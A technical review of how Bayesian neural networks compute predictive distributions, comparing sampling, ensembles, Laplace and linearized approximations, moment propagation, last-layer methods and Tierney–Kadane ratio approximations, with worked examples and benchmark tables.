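Hamiltonian Monte Carlo often gave better forecasts than standard training or deep ensembles. Izmailov and colleagues found that the predictive distributions of deep ensembles, which are sometimes treated as a substitute for sampling that needs less compute, differed from those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The ensembles came about as close to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as a standard sampler that uses small batches of data, and closer than variational inference.

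But the sampled networks did surprisingly badly when the test inputs differed systematically from the training inputs. Arnstad and colleagues describe a cause that later work identified in images of handwritten digits. Some pixels are black in every training image, so their weights have no effect on the fit and keep their prior distribution. When noise in a test image makes these pixels nonzero, the random weights disturb the prediction. Better sampling cannot fix this, because the flaw comes from the prior and is also present in the exact predictive. Arnstad and colleagues made a fully connected network more robust to such noise by using a prior that lets weights be exactly zero, though it was still less robust than a network trained in the ordinary way.

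For regression, it also matters which aspect of the prediction has converged. Arnstad and colleagues predicted Boston house prices with a small and a larger network, using five random train-test splits. They used NUTS, a self-tuning version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, as the reference. The Boomerang sampler instead moves along elliptical paths around a Gaussian fitted at the starting weights.

| Parameters | Sampler | Root mean squared error | CRPS | Log score | Coverage of 90% intervals |
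|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 752 | NUTS | 2.86 | 1.57 | 2.48 | 91% |
| 752 | Boomerang | 2.88 | 1.58 | 2.48 | 90% |
| 5,852 | NUTS | 2.73 | 1.48 | 2.44 | 89% |
| 5,852 | Boomerang | 2.75 | 1.48 | 2.55 | 82% |

On the larger network, the Boomerang chains stayed near their starting points. In a separate check, four different starting points all underestimated the noise, and the chains only partly corrected this. The root mean squared error and the CRPS hardly show the failure, but the intervals are too narrow and contain 82% of the outcomes, with a standard error of two to three percentage points. Even for a sampler that did reach the right noise level, the error of the predicted mean settled long before the noise level did, so the predicted mean may have converged when the interval around it has not.

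### Better draws or more draws

More draws reduce only the sampling error. If the draws come from a poor approximation to the posterior, their average converges to the wrong predictive distribution. Kristiadi and colleagues argue that the approximation error usually matters more than the sampling error, and that researchers should therefore work on better approximations to the weight posterior.

Their main evidence is a comparison of 10 draws from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with 10,000 from a Laplace approximation. Both methods sampled only the last-layer weights of an image classifier and used the same prior and likelihood. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had a log score of 0.275 (lower is better), compared with 0.311 for Laplace. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3.4 percentage points for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 10.5 for Laplace.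 On CIFAR-10 the advantage was much smaller, with log scores of 0.158 and 0.161 and gaps of 4.2 and 4.9 points.

Kristiadi and colleagues then improved the Laplace approximation with a normalizing flow, a series of invertible transformations that can bend a Gaussian into other shapes. Five transformations were enough to lower the log score on Fashion-MNIST from 0.308 to 0.270 with 20 draws, the same score as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with 600 draws.

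But other results in the same paper show that a method can score well without an accurate posterior. When Kristiadi and colleagues kept the crude Laplace approximation and replaced the 10,000 draws with an approximate formula for the average, the confidence gap on Fashion-MNIST fell from 10.5 points to 3.3. They caution against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the formula ignores some of the uncertainty, and this happens to offset the excess uncertainty of the Laplace approximation.

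A single network also did well once its confidence was rescaled with one number. Its log scores (lower is better) were 0.269 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.155 on CIFAR-10, against 0.270 and 0.158 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Sampling was clearly better only on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, scoring 0.885 against the rescaled network's 0.916. On CIFAR-100, the Laplace approximation was much closer to the sampled posterior than an unrescaled single network was, but its log score was worse (0.987 against 0.937).

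Rescaling suits this kind of classification because one number can correct confidence that is too high everywhere. In regression, the case for an accurate posterior looks somewhat stronger. On the Boston data, Arnstad and colleagues compared a sampler with a variational approximation under the same prior, which allows weights of zero. The sampler had a CRPS of 1.63 on the small network and 1.56 on the larger one, against 1.79 and 1.99 for the variational approximation. The gain came from predicted means that were closer to the outcomes rather than from calibration, since coverage was close to 90% for both methods.

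### Sampling for about the price of training

Sommer and Rügamer argue that computation time is no longer a good reason to avoid accurate sampling. Training a network in the usual way and starting a chain from the resulting weights avoids the time spent searching for a plausible region. Sampling then takes about as long as training, whereas it used to take 10 or 100 times as long. To cover several peaks of the posterior, one can train several networks and run a chain from each in parallel.

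The trained networks that start the chains form a deep ensemble, and the chains add the uncertainty around each network. In the normal-mean example, every ensemble member would converge to ȳ, so averaging their predictions would give only the plug-in predictive, however many members there were. In a real network, the members end up at different peaks, which provides some epistemic uncertainty but still omits the spread around each peak. *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (Duffield, Donatella and colleagues, 2024) shows that a small change to the members' training adds this spread. Gradient descent is the limit of a stochastic-gradient sampler as its injected noise goes to zero, so restoring the noise turns the ensemble into parallel chains that converge to the posterior.

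Sommer and Rügamer compared the methods on the airfoil dataset, a standard regression benchmark, using a network with three hidden layers of 16 units. They ran one chain or ten, with 1,000 draws each. Both had a better log score than variational inference, the Laplace approximation and an ensemble of ten networks. An ensemble needed 35 members to match the single chain, and took longer to train even with ten processor cores.

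This is strong evidence against the idea that sampling must be slow, though it comes from one small dataset and three random seeds. It also leaves out the compute needed to make forecasts. The single chain needs 1,000 runs of the network per forecast and the 35-member ensemble needs 35, so over enough forecasts the ensemble uses less compute in total.

For larger models, Sommer and Rügamer collected results from three other papers. The table gives the log predictive densities from these results as log scores, so lower is better.

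| Model and task | Parameters sampled | Measure | Alternative | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | Log score | 0.30 (ensemble) | 0.26 |
| | | Accuracy | 90% (ensemble) | 91% |
| Vision transformer, Imagenette | 22 million | Log score | 0.99 (ensemble) | 0.77 |
| | | Accuracy | 77% (ensemble) | 77% |
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | Log score | 0.56 (averaged weights) | 0.31 |
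| | | Calibration error | 0.014 (averaged weights) | 0.005 |
| Llama 3, fine-tuned | 218 million of 8 billion | Detecting unfamiliar text (1 is perfect) | 0.80 (ordinary training) | 0.95 |
| | | Loss on English text (lower is better) | 4.20 (ordinary training) | 4.40 |

Sampling usually does better on measures of uncertainty. It matches the ensemble's accuracy for the vision transformer, but for the language model Llama 3 it has a higher loss on English text than ordinary training. Sommer and Rügamer summarize the table as consistent parity or superiority, which overstates the Llama 3 result. For the two largest models, the table compares sampling only with single networks, so it shows an advantage over ensembles only up to 22 million parameters. None of the tasks is regression.

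The samplers for large models also do not draw from the exact posterior. Computing every gradient from all the data is too slow with a large dataset, so they estimate each gradient from a small random batch. The ResNet-18 and vision transformer results come from *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (Sommer, Diao and colleagues, 2026), which proves that the type of sampler it uses converges to the wrong distribution if the error in this estimate is larger in some directions than in others. The paper reduces the problem by rescaling the weights to even out the error. In a ten-dimensional test with correlated noise, this lowered its measure of squared bias from 0.50 to 0.055, compared with 0.0001 for exact gradients.

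Arnstad and colleagues still think samplers that are exact in the limit require too much computation to be practical for larger networks. Sommer and Rügamer's view is compatible with this. They admit that nobody can guarantee convergence with a realistic amount of computation, and claim only that sampling gives a better approximation than the alternatives for a similar amount.

Sampling has another advantage that a single log score does not measure. Each draw of the weights is a complete function, so someone who has stored the draws can later forecast at new inputs, predict jointly at several inputs, or separate epistemic from aleatoric variance. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) cautions that abandoning the weights and working only with functions "risks suspending valuable insights".

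Each forecast still requires a lot of computation, which Sommer and Rügamer call the key practical bottleneck once sampling itself works. By their count, a forecast from 10 chains with 1,000 draws each can take up to 1,000 times as long as one from a single network, even when ten processor cores share the work. Researchers often reduce the computation by thinning, or keeping only every tenth or hundredth draw, but this discards draws without regard to how informative they are. Sommer and Rügamer would rather store all the draws on disk and then compress them into a smaller set chosen for the task, and they say that methods for doing so are underexplored.

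A predicted mean needs fewer draws than an accurate tail probability, so the amount of compression possible depends on the forecast. In the normal-mean example with n = 4, estimating the density three units from the center takes about 1,200 independent draws to match the relative accuracy that 10 draws give at the center.

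## Computing the predictive distribution without sampling

When a model is linear in its weights and the weight posterior is Gaussian, the predictive distribution has a closed form and can be computed without sampling weights. Real networks are not linear in their weights, so getting a closed form requires simplifying the network. The methods below keep an approximate weight posterior and simplify the step from weights to predictions, whereas Rodemann and colleagues apply Laplace's method to the predictive density itself.

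### Linearizing the network

Let θ* be the fitted weights, and let J(x) be the row of derivatives of the output with respect to each weight, taken at θ*. For weights close to θ*,

f_θ(x) ≈ f_θ*(x) + J(x)(θ − θ*).

The right-hand side is linear in the weights but can still be any curve in x. If the weight posterior is N(θ*, Σ), the last term is a weighted sum of jointly normal variables, so it is normal with mean zero and variance JΣJᵀ. Adding independent noise gives

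p(y|x,D) ≈ N(y; f_θ*(x), JΣJᵀ + σ²).

Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, call this the linearized Laplace approximation and trace it to work from 1992. Its mean is the same as the plug-in predictive mean. The epistemic variance JΣJᵀ is large where the prediction depends heavily on weights that the data leave uncertain.

Take a network with two weights and an input where J = (2, 0.5). Suppose that Σ is diagonal with entries 0.04 and 0.16, and that the noise variance is 0.25. Then

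JΣJᵀ + σ² = 2² × 0.04 + 0.5² × 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.45.

The standard deviation is 0.67, so the 95% interval extends 1.31 either side of the prediction, compared with 0.98 for the plug-in interval. The second weight is more uncertain than the first, but it adds only a quarter as much variance because the prediction hardly depends on it. If the two weights had a correlation of −0.5, their errors would partly cancel, and the interval would extend 1.19 either side.

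### Which model should make the predictions

One could also draw weights from the same Gaussian and run the original network with each draw. Foong and colleagues found that this sampling forecast worse than linearizing on standard regression datasets, even though linearizing adds an approximation. They used networks with one hidden layer of 50 tanh units. The table gives log scores, where lower is better.

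| Dataset | Plug-in | Laplace, sampled | Laplace, linearized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 2.69 | 2.85 | 2.57 |
| Concrete strength | 3.22 | 3.27 | 3.05 |
| Energy efficiency | 1.12 | 2.77 | 0.82 |
| Wine quality | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.97 |
| Yacht resistance | 2.51 | 3.75 | 1.01 |

Sampling did worse than ignoring uncertainty about the weights. Many of the sampled networks underfit, meaning they fit even the training data badly, and their averaged predictive distribution is far too wide.

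Immer, Korzepa and Bauer explain why in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*. The Laplace approximation needs the second derivatives of the log posterior. For one observation with Gaussian noise, the second derivative of the negative log-likelihood is

[JᵀJ − (y − f)H] / σ²,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the network's output. H is expensive to compute, and including it can produce a matrix that is not a valid inverse covariance. Most implementations therefore drop it, which is known as the generalized Gauss–Newton approximation. With S₀ for the prior covariance, this leaves

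Σ⁻¹ = S₀⁻¹ + [J(x₁)ᵀJ(x₁) + … + J(x_n)ᵀJ(x_n)] / σ².

For a network that is linear in its weights, H is zero, so dropping it changes nothing. In regression with known noise, N(θ*, Σ) is therefore the exact posterior of the linearized network if θ* is at a peak. Immer and colleagues conclude that the linearized network should also make the predictions. Sampling weights from this Gaussian and running the original network with them combines the linearized network's posterior with the original network's predictions.

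A two-weight classifier, 5 tanh(wx + b), illustrates the problem on data whose class switches from 0 to 1 as x increases. The exact posterior is skewed and allows only positive slopes w, while the Gaussian approximation is symmetric and extends to negative slopes. In the original network, a draw with a negative slope reverses the predicted classes. The linearized network extrapolates from the behavior near θ*, so the same draw distorts the prediction much less, and the averaged prediction closely resembles the one from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

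Sampling from the Gaussian can severely reduce accuracy in larger networks. On CIFAR-10, it gave an accuracy of 22%, against 81% for the linearized network with the same Gaussian. But the plug-in network also had an accuracy of 81%, and its log score was 0.605, against 0.601 for the linearized network. Linearizing therefore recovered the accuracy that the Laplace approximation lost through sampling, but it predicted only slightly better than the plug-in network.

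Immer and colleagues explain well why the sampled forecasts fail. Their argument doesn't show that the linearized network's predictive distribution is close to the original network's exact one, because the two networks are different models. Foong and colleagues are more cautious, writing that linearization seems to make up for a poor Gaussian approximation.

### Uncertainty in the gaps between clusters

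Suppose the training inputs form two clusters with nothing between them. Many curves pass through both clusters but differ in the middle, so the epistemic variance should rise there. Foong and colleagues tested this on noisy points from a sine wave. The error bars widened in the gap with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and linearized Laplace, but were about as narrow there as at the data with mean-field variational inference, which gives each weight an independent Gaussian.

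Part of the reason is simple algebra. Consider a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, and suppose that only the output weights are uncertain. If these are independent with variances v₁ to v_M, the epistemic variance is

Var[f(x)] = v₁h₁(x)² + … + v_M h_M(x)² + v_b,

where h_i(x) is the output of hidden unit i and v_b is the variance of the output bias. A ReLU unit's squared output is a convex function of x, and so is the sum. A convex function cannot exceed the larger of its two end values anywhere between them. If the variance is 0.1 at both clusters, it is therefore at most 0.1 throughout the gap. Correlated weights escape this limit, because their errors can cancel at the clusters and not in between.

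The proof doesn't cover networks in which all the weights are uncertain, but Foong and colleagues saw the same convex shape in one they tested. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) reports that, with clusters in five dimensions, mean-field inference was often more confident between the clusters than at them.

Foong and colleagues sorted each real dataset by one input, held out the middle third as the test set, and repeated this for every input. Mean-field inference and linearized Laplace did about equally well on seven of nine datasets, but mean-field inference failed badly on naval propulsion and energy efficiency. With tanh units, its average log score on the energy data was 100, against 6.5 for linearized Laplace, though both methods' scores varied a lot between splits.

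On the naval data the scores were 385 and 15.7. Foong and colleagues count 15.7, the score for linearized Laplace, as avoiding a catastrophe, but the same method scored −6.4 on ordinary random splits of the data, so its forecasts in the gaps were still far too confident. (The outcomes span a tiny range, so a good forecast has a density above 1 and a negative log score.) Sampled Laplace, which did so badly on random splits, scored better in the gaps, at −2.2, because forecasts that are too wide everywhere are an advantage when the test points are unlike the training points.

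Linearization also works poorly with ReLU units. Their derivative jumps when a unit switches on, so J jumps as x changes, and Foong and colleagues found abrupt steps in the error bars. They therefore used tanh units, although later work such as *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) applies the same formula to ReLU networks.

### The cost of a large covariance matrix

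The matrix Σ has an entry for every pair of weights. For the regression network with 5,852 parameters mentioned earlier, it has 34 million entries and takes up about 137 megabytes. For ResNet-18 it would take up about 500 terabytes. Inverting the matrix takes time proportional to the cube of the number of weights.

A formula that avoids sampling can also be slow to evaluate. For the smaller network, computing JΣJᵀ takes about 34 million multiplications per input, while running the network takes about 6,000. One forecast from the formula therefore takes as much arithmetic as several thousand runs of the network, though computers handle large matrix products efficiently.

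For bigger networks, one has to simplify Σ. *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) lists the usual choices: keep only the diagonal, approximate each layer's block by a product of two small matrices (a Kronecker factorization), use a low-rank matrix, or treat only the last layer as uncertain. Immer and colleagues instead use the fact that a linear model with a Gaussian prior on its weights is also a Gaussian process, in which the covariance between the outputs at x and x′ is J(x)S₀J(x′)ᵀ. The matrix to invert then has one row per training point instead of one per weight.

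When there are many training points, one can use a subset. On CIFAR-10, Immer and colleagues used 3,200 training images, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 1.7 percentage points. The gap was 8.4 points for the linearized network with a Kronecker-factored Σ and 6.6 for the plug-in network. They attribute the improvement to the correlations between weights that the Gaussian process keeps. If they are right, simplifying Σ worsened calibration by more than linearizing improved it.

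### Passing means and variances through the layers

One can also propagate uncertainty layer by layer instead of linearizing the whole network at once. Each layer takes a mean and variance for every incoming activation and computes them for every outgoing one. Hernández-Lobato and Adams (2015), in *Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks*, gave each weight an independent Gaussian distribution and derived the mean and variance formulas for ReLU units.

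Consider a unit with two inputs. Both inputs have mean 1, and their variances are 0.2 and 0.8. The weights on them have means 1 and −0.5 and variances of 0.2 each. (Hernández-Lobato and Adams also divide by the square root of the number of inputs, which is left out here.) The mean of the weighted sum is

1 × 1 + (−0.5) × 1 = 0.5.

Each weight-input product adds three terms to the variance: the squared mean of the weight times the variance of the input, the variance of the weight times the squared mean of the input, and the product of the two variances. The first weight-input product adds 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.04 = 0.44 and the second adds 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.16 = 0.56, so the total variance is 1.

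The sum then goes through the ReLU. If we treat it as normal with mean μ and standard deviation s, the output has

mean = μΦ(μ/s) + sφ(μ/s),

mean square = (μ² + s²)Φ(μ/s) + μsφ(μ/s),

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With μ = 0.5 and s = 1, the mean is 0.70 and the variance is 1.04 − 0.70², or 0.55.

The actual ReLU output is zero with probability 31% and otherwise follows the positive part of the normal curve. The approximation replaces this distribution with N(0.70, 0.55), which puts 17% of its probability below zero, although a ReLU output is never negative. The next layer sums many such outputs, which reduces the effect of this error because a sum of many weakly dependent terms is close to normal. At the last layer, adding the noise variance gives a Gaussian predictive distribution.

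To train the network, Hernández-Lobato and Adams compute the density Z of an observed outcome under this predictive distribution. They then add v ∂log Z/∂m to each weight's mean m, where v is the weight's variance, so more uncertain weights move further for the same gradient. They update v with a similar formula.

The method assumes that the weights are independent and that the activations within each layer are independent. The second assumption fails even when the first holds, because units in the same layer share their inputs. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) gives an extreme example in which m hidden units all copy the same input, which has variance 1, and the output is their average. The output also has variance 1, but a method that treats the units as independent computes 1/m. With 100 units, its intervals would be a tenth of the correct width.

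Probabilistic backpropagation did clearly better on regression data than the variational method of its day. Its log score (lower is better) was 1.63 against 3.44 on the yacht data, and 2.57 against 2.90 on Boston house prices. It took 13 seconds on the Boston data, while the variational method took 1,035 seconds, mostly because that method had to be rerun 30 times to tune its settings. The variances from probabilistic backpropagation were also useful for choosing new data. When Hernández-Lobato and Adams added nine yacht measurements to a small training set, picking those with the largest predictive variance gave a root mean squared error of 4.06, compared with 5.39 for random picks.

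Later methods outperformed probabilistic backpropagation. With the same random splits and number of hidden units, the linearized Laplace approximation of Foong and colleagues scored 1.01 on the yacht data (lower is better). On the energy data it scored 0.82, compared with 2.04 for probabilistic backpropagation.

### Keeping the correlations between units

In *Deterministic Variational Inference for Robust Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wu, Nowozin and colleagues (2018) keep the covariance between every pair of units in a layer. The mean of the product of two ReLU outputs has no simple exact formula, so the researchers combine a formula that is accurate for very large inputs with a correction near zero. They still assume that a layer's weights are independent of its incoming activations and that the weighted sums are close to normally distributed. When they checked one input to a network with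 two layers of 128 units, the resulting distributions closely matched 20,000 draws.

Wu and colleagues' network predicts both the mean and the log of the noise variance, ℓ. If ℓ is normal with mean ℓ̄ and variance s_ℓ², the expected noise variance is exp(ℓ̄ + s_ℓ²/2). Adding the epistemic variance of the mean gives the predictive variance. For example, if the central estimate of the noise variance, exp(ℓ̄), is 0.25 and s_ℓ² is 0.2, the expected noise variance is 0.276. They use a normal distribution with the combined variance, but averaging over an uncertain noise level gives heavier tails than a normal distribution. Intervals with very high nominal coverage will therefore tend to be too narrow, even if the variance is exactly right.

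Wu and colleagues estimate that keeping the covariances takes about as long as 300 draws for layers of practical size. A version that keeps only the variances takes about as long as one draw, and they found it retained most of the predictive performance.

Accurate forecasts may not show that the formula behind them is accurate. Kuang and Lin point out that when a method uses the same formula for training and prediction, training can compensate for errors in the formula. Suppose a single weight a multiplies a standard normal variable. The result has variance a², but a faulty formula gives 2a. If the outcomes have variance σ², training sets a to σ²/2. The formula then gives the correct variance, σ², even though both the weight and the formula are wrong.

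Kuang and Lin derived exact means and covariances for one layer with ReLU and several other activation functions. They trained networks by sampling and tested only the prediction step, comparing it with a large number of draws. On variational networks with one hidden layer, their formula's KL divergence from the sampled predictive distribution was about a tenth of an earlier method's. The formula was still not exact, because the product of a random weight and a random activation is not normally distributed. Errors can also build up with depth. In one of their examples, a network with two step functions always outputs zero, but the formula gives it an arbitrarily large variance.

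### A single pass after training

Li, Klasson and colleagues (2024), in *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning*, separate prediction from training. They take a Gaussian weight posterior obtained by any method and pass its means and covariances through the network once. They approximate each activation function by its tangent at the mean input.

For the unit above, with a mean input of 0.5 and a variance of 1, the tangent of the ReLU has slope 1, so the approximate output distribution is N(0.5, 1). The exact mean and variance are 0.70 and 0.55. The approximate distribution has the correct shape above zero, because the ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged. But if the mean input were −0.5, the tangent would be flat and the approximate output would have no variance, although the unit would be active 31% of the time and its true variance would be 0.17.

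Li and colleagues compared their method with 1,000 draws and with the linearized network on eleven regression datasets, using the same Laplace posterior for all three. The table gives log scores for five of them. (The outcomes are on a different scale from those in the earlier table.)

| Dataset | Sampling | Linearized network | Layer by layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servo | 3.80 | 1.05 | 1.44 |
| Concrete strength | 1.61 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
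| Airfoil noise | 1.79 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Communities and crime | 1.85 | 1.28 | 2.66 |
| Power plant | 1.35 | −0.06 | −0.06 |

Working layer by layer does about as well as linearizing the whole network, except on the crime data, which have 127 inputs, where its result is bad and very variable. Both methods usually beat sampling by a wide margin, for the reason Immer and colleagues gave.

With a mean-field variational posterior, the method of Li and colleagues also scored better than sampling on nine of the eleven datasets, for example 0.83 against 0.94 on concrete strength. One thousand draws already come close to the exact average over the weights, so a formula that scores much better must be computing something other than that average. One likely reason for the better scores is that Li and colleagues tuned the variance of their own forecasts with a scaling factor chosen on validation data.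 The results show that the forecasts are good, but they are weak evidence of how accurately the method approximates the predictive distribution of the given posterior.

The method also extends to transformers, the networks behind language models, if one ignores the uncertainty in the attention scores. With GPT-2, its log score was better than sampling's on one language task and worse on two others.

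### Uncertainty only in the last layer

If only the weights of the last layer are uncertain, there is nothing left to approximate. Let h(x) be the vector of outputs of the last hidden layer, usually called the features. With all the earlier weights fixed, the network is f(x) = wᵀh(x), an ordinary linear regression on the features. For a Gaussian prior and known Gaussian noise, the posterior of w is exactly normal with some mean w̄ and covariance S, and

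p(y|x,D) = N(y; w̄ᵀh(x), h(x)ᵀS h(x) + σ²).

This is the linearized predictive with h(x) in place of J, and the linearization is now exact. S is also small. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) uses 64 features, so S has 4,096 entries and the extra time is negligible compared with running the rest of the network. Most practical versions of the Laplace approximation use only the last layer, according to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026).

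One can learn the features by training the network in the usual way, and then apply Bayes' rule to the last layer. Alternatively, one can choose the features to maximize the marginal likelihood, which is the density the model gives to the training outcomes after averaging over w. *Multi-stage model predictive control for slug flow crystallizers using uncertainty-aware surrogate models* (2025) does this for a network that helps to control a chemical process. Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, train the features together with a variational posterior for w, without sampling, and report better accuracy and calibration than their baselines in regression and classification.

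The predictive distribution is exact only for a model whose features are known, so Rodemann and colleagues call the last-layer approach a different modeling choice rather than a solution for the full network. If the fixed layers give an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one, the two inputs get the same variance, however far apart they are. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) argues that last-layer models cannot properly forecast uncertainty where data are sparse, and that a Gaussian predictive distribution cannot be skewed or have heavy tails.

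The objection about sparse data is right in principle but too broad. When Foong and colleagues fixed the earlier weights of a ReLU network and used Bayesian linear regression for the last layer, the variance rose in the gap between two clusters of data. Mean-field inference over all the weights failed the same test, so modelling correlations within one layer worked better here than modelling independent uncertainty in every layer. A more flexible last layer may not help much. In *Last Layer Empirical Bayes*, Villecroze, Wang and Loaiza-Ganem (2025) learned a non-Gaussian prior for the last layer from the data, and it performed on par with existing approaches.

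### An exact predictive with several peaks

The last-layer formula also makes it possible to study uncertainty about the features. Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, suppose that the inner weights can take only J possible settings, Θ₁ to Θ_J, with prior probabilities ρ₁ to ρ_J. The last-layer weights keep their Gaussian prior. Each setting of the inner weights fixes the features and gives an exact Gaussian predictive, so the full predictive is a weighted average of J Gaussians:

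p(y|x,D) = π₁ p(y|x,D,Θ₁) + … + π_J p(y|x,D,Θ_J).

The weight π_j is proportional to ρ_j times the marginal likelihood of the training data under Θ_j, which linear regression also gives exactly.

For example, suppose two settings are equally probable a priori and their log marginal likelihoods differ by 2 nats. Their posterior weights are then 0.88 and 0.12. If the better setting predicts N(1, 0.25) and the other predicts N(−1, 0.25), the mixture has a variance of 0.67, compared with 0.25 for the better one. The log marginal likelihood adds up evidence over all the observations, so with more data the difference could easily be 10 nats. The second setting would then have a weight of about 0.00005, and one Gaussian would be enough.

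To find out which of these cases is typical, Fisher and Marzouk drew 200,000 settings of the inner weights from a Gaussian for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, and counted how many settings had a weight above one in a million. With 10 inputs, up to 98% of the settings exceeded that threshold for some sizes of network and training set. With 100 or 1,000 inputs and about as many observations as hidden units, often only one setting did.

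That last result could come from having too few settings. A network with 100 inputs and 100 hidden units has 10,000 inner weights, and 200,000 random settings hardly cover a space with that many dimensions. One setting can have by far the highest marginal likelihood just because the others fit even worse. Fisher and Marzouk therefore also constructed 1,000 settings that all had the same, nearly optimal marginal likelihood. These settings made different predictions at new inputs, so they were not just relabeled copies of one network. With them, the predictive distribution had several peaks even where the random settings had produced only one.

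Several peaks in the weight posterior can therefore produce several peaks in the predictive distribution, and a Gaussian around one fitted network misses all but one of them. With a continuous prior, intermediate networks might fill the gaps between these peaks, giving the predictive distribution a single broad peak. Even then, as Fisher and Marzouk note, an approximation built on one good setting of the weights would be too narrow.

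In the second experiment, the predictive variance also did not shrink when the number of observations, inputs and hidden units all grew in proportion. Fisher and Marzouk take this as a sign that the prior's influence on large Bayesian networks may never fully disappear. The evidence is suggestive at best, because they used the observed outcomes to construct the settings, so a modeller could not have chosen their prior in advance. They also suggest that the exact predictive of a large network may be poorly calibrated, and that linearized Laplace and last-layer methods may work well partly because they leave out some of its uncertainty.

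## Refitting the model on a candidate outcome

The methods in the last section average over an approximate weight posterior. One can avoid this average by returning to the ratio p(y|x,D) = p(D with the pair (x,y) added) / p(D). Both normalizing constants are integrals over the weights, and Laplace's method estimates each one from the height and curvature of its integrand at the peak. One therefore fits the network twice, once to the training data alone and once with a candidate outcome y added, and takes the ratio of the two estimates. If the network can fit y without fitting the other data much worse, y has a high predictive density.

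### A ratio of two Laplace approximations

Let L(θ) = log p(D|θ) + log p(θ), which is highest at the fitted weights θ*. Adding the candidate gives L_y(θ) = L(θ) + log p(y|x,θ), which is highest at some other weights θ_y. Let A and A_y be the matrices of second derivatives of −L and −L_y at their respective peaks. Laplace's method replaces each integrand with a Gaussian curve of the same height and curvature. For q weights, this gives

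p(D) ≈ (2π)^(q/2) |A|^(−1/2) exp[L(θ*)],

where |A| is the determinant. The integral with the candidate added has the same form, so the powers of 2π cancel in the ratio:

p(y|x,D) ≈ √(|A|/|A_y|) · exp[L_y(θ_y) − L(θ*)].

This formula comes from Tierney and Kadane's *Accurate Approximations for Posterior Moments and Marginal Densities* (1986). They approximated the posterior average of any positive function of the parameters, and the predictive density is the special case where that function is p(y|x,θ). They treat this case in a short section and mention a similar approximation that Leonard published in 1982.

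Their new step was to expand the numerator around its own peak instead of expanding both integrals around θ*. Laplace's method for a single integral typically has a relative error of order 1/n. The two integrands have nearly the same shape, so their errors are nearly equal and mostly cancel in the ratio, leaving an error of order 1/n². With 100 observations, this reduces the error from the order of 1% to the order of 0.01%.

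Tierney and Kadane tested the general method on survival data from 82 heart-transplant candidates, using a model with three parameters. The posterior means and standard deviations were within about 4% of those from numerical integration, and computing them took 0.15 seconds instead of 3. They also approximated the marginal density of each parameter, but had to renormalize these densities because they integrated to about 1.2 instead of 1. For a marginal density, the integral in the numerator has one dimension fewer than the one in the denominator, so less of the approximation error cancels. A predictive density avoids this mismatch because its two integrals have the same number of dimensions.

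The method assumes that one peak of the posterior dominates, but a neural network's posterior has astronomically many. Relabeled copies of the same network don't affect the ratio, because they multiply its numerator and denominator by the same number. Peaks that represent different functions are a problem, because the formula covers only the one that training found. The refit should also start from θ*, because a fresh training run could end at another peak, and the difference in height between the two peaks could easily exceed the effect of one added observation.

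### Self-supervised Laplace approximation

Rodemann and colleagues apply this ratio to Bayesian neural networks under the name self-supervised Laplace approximation, or SSLA. Taking logs splits it into three changes:

log p(y|x,D) ≈ [log p(D|θ_y) + log p(y|x,θ_y) − log p(D|θ*)] + [log p(θ_y) − log p(θ*)] − ½[log|A_y| − log|A|].

The three brackets are, in order, the changes in log-likelihood, log-prior, and log-curvature. If the prior is part of the function being maximized, as in the paper's printed algorithm, this is the formula of Tierney and Kadane. The paper's derivation differs slightly, because it maximizes the likelihood alone and then multiplies by the prior density at the maximum.

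The name comes from self-training, in which a model treats its own predictions as if they were data. The printed SSLA algorithm does this as follows:

1. Fit the network to the training data to get θ*.
2. Predict a single outcome ŷ at the new input x.
3. Add (x,ŷ) to the data and refit, which gives new weights θ̃.
4. Compute the curvature before and after the refit.
5. For any y of interest, add up the three changes, using θ̃ for the refitted weights.

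In the ratio above, each candidate y has its own refitted weights θ_y, but the printed algorithm refits only on ŷ and uses the resulting weights for every outcome.

Even one refit per forecast is slow, so Rodemann and colleagues also propose ASSLA, which leaves the weights at θ*. The training log-likelihood and the prior then cancel, leaving

log p(y|x,D) ≈ log p(y|x,θ*) − ½[log|A + A_new(y)| − log|A|],

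where A_new(y) is the curvature that the new observation adds. The first term is the log density of the plug-in predictive, so any difference from the plug-in predictive has to come from the curvature.

To justify the shortcut, they prove that one extra observation moves the fitted weights by an amount of order 1/n. If an observation's log-likelihood changes by at most L times the distance the weights move, skipping the refit causes an error of order L/n. The curvature and the prior change by similarly small amounts.

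This error vanishes as the data grows, but so does epistemic uncertainty. In the normal-mean example, the epistemic variance is σ²/n, so an error of order 1/n can be as large as the difference between the exact and plug-in predictives. A better shortcut is to take a single Newton step from θ* toward θ_y, using the gradient and curvature at θ*. Tierney and Kadane note that this is enough to keep the error at order 1/n².

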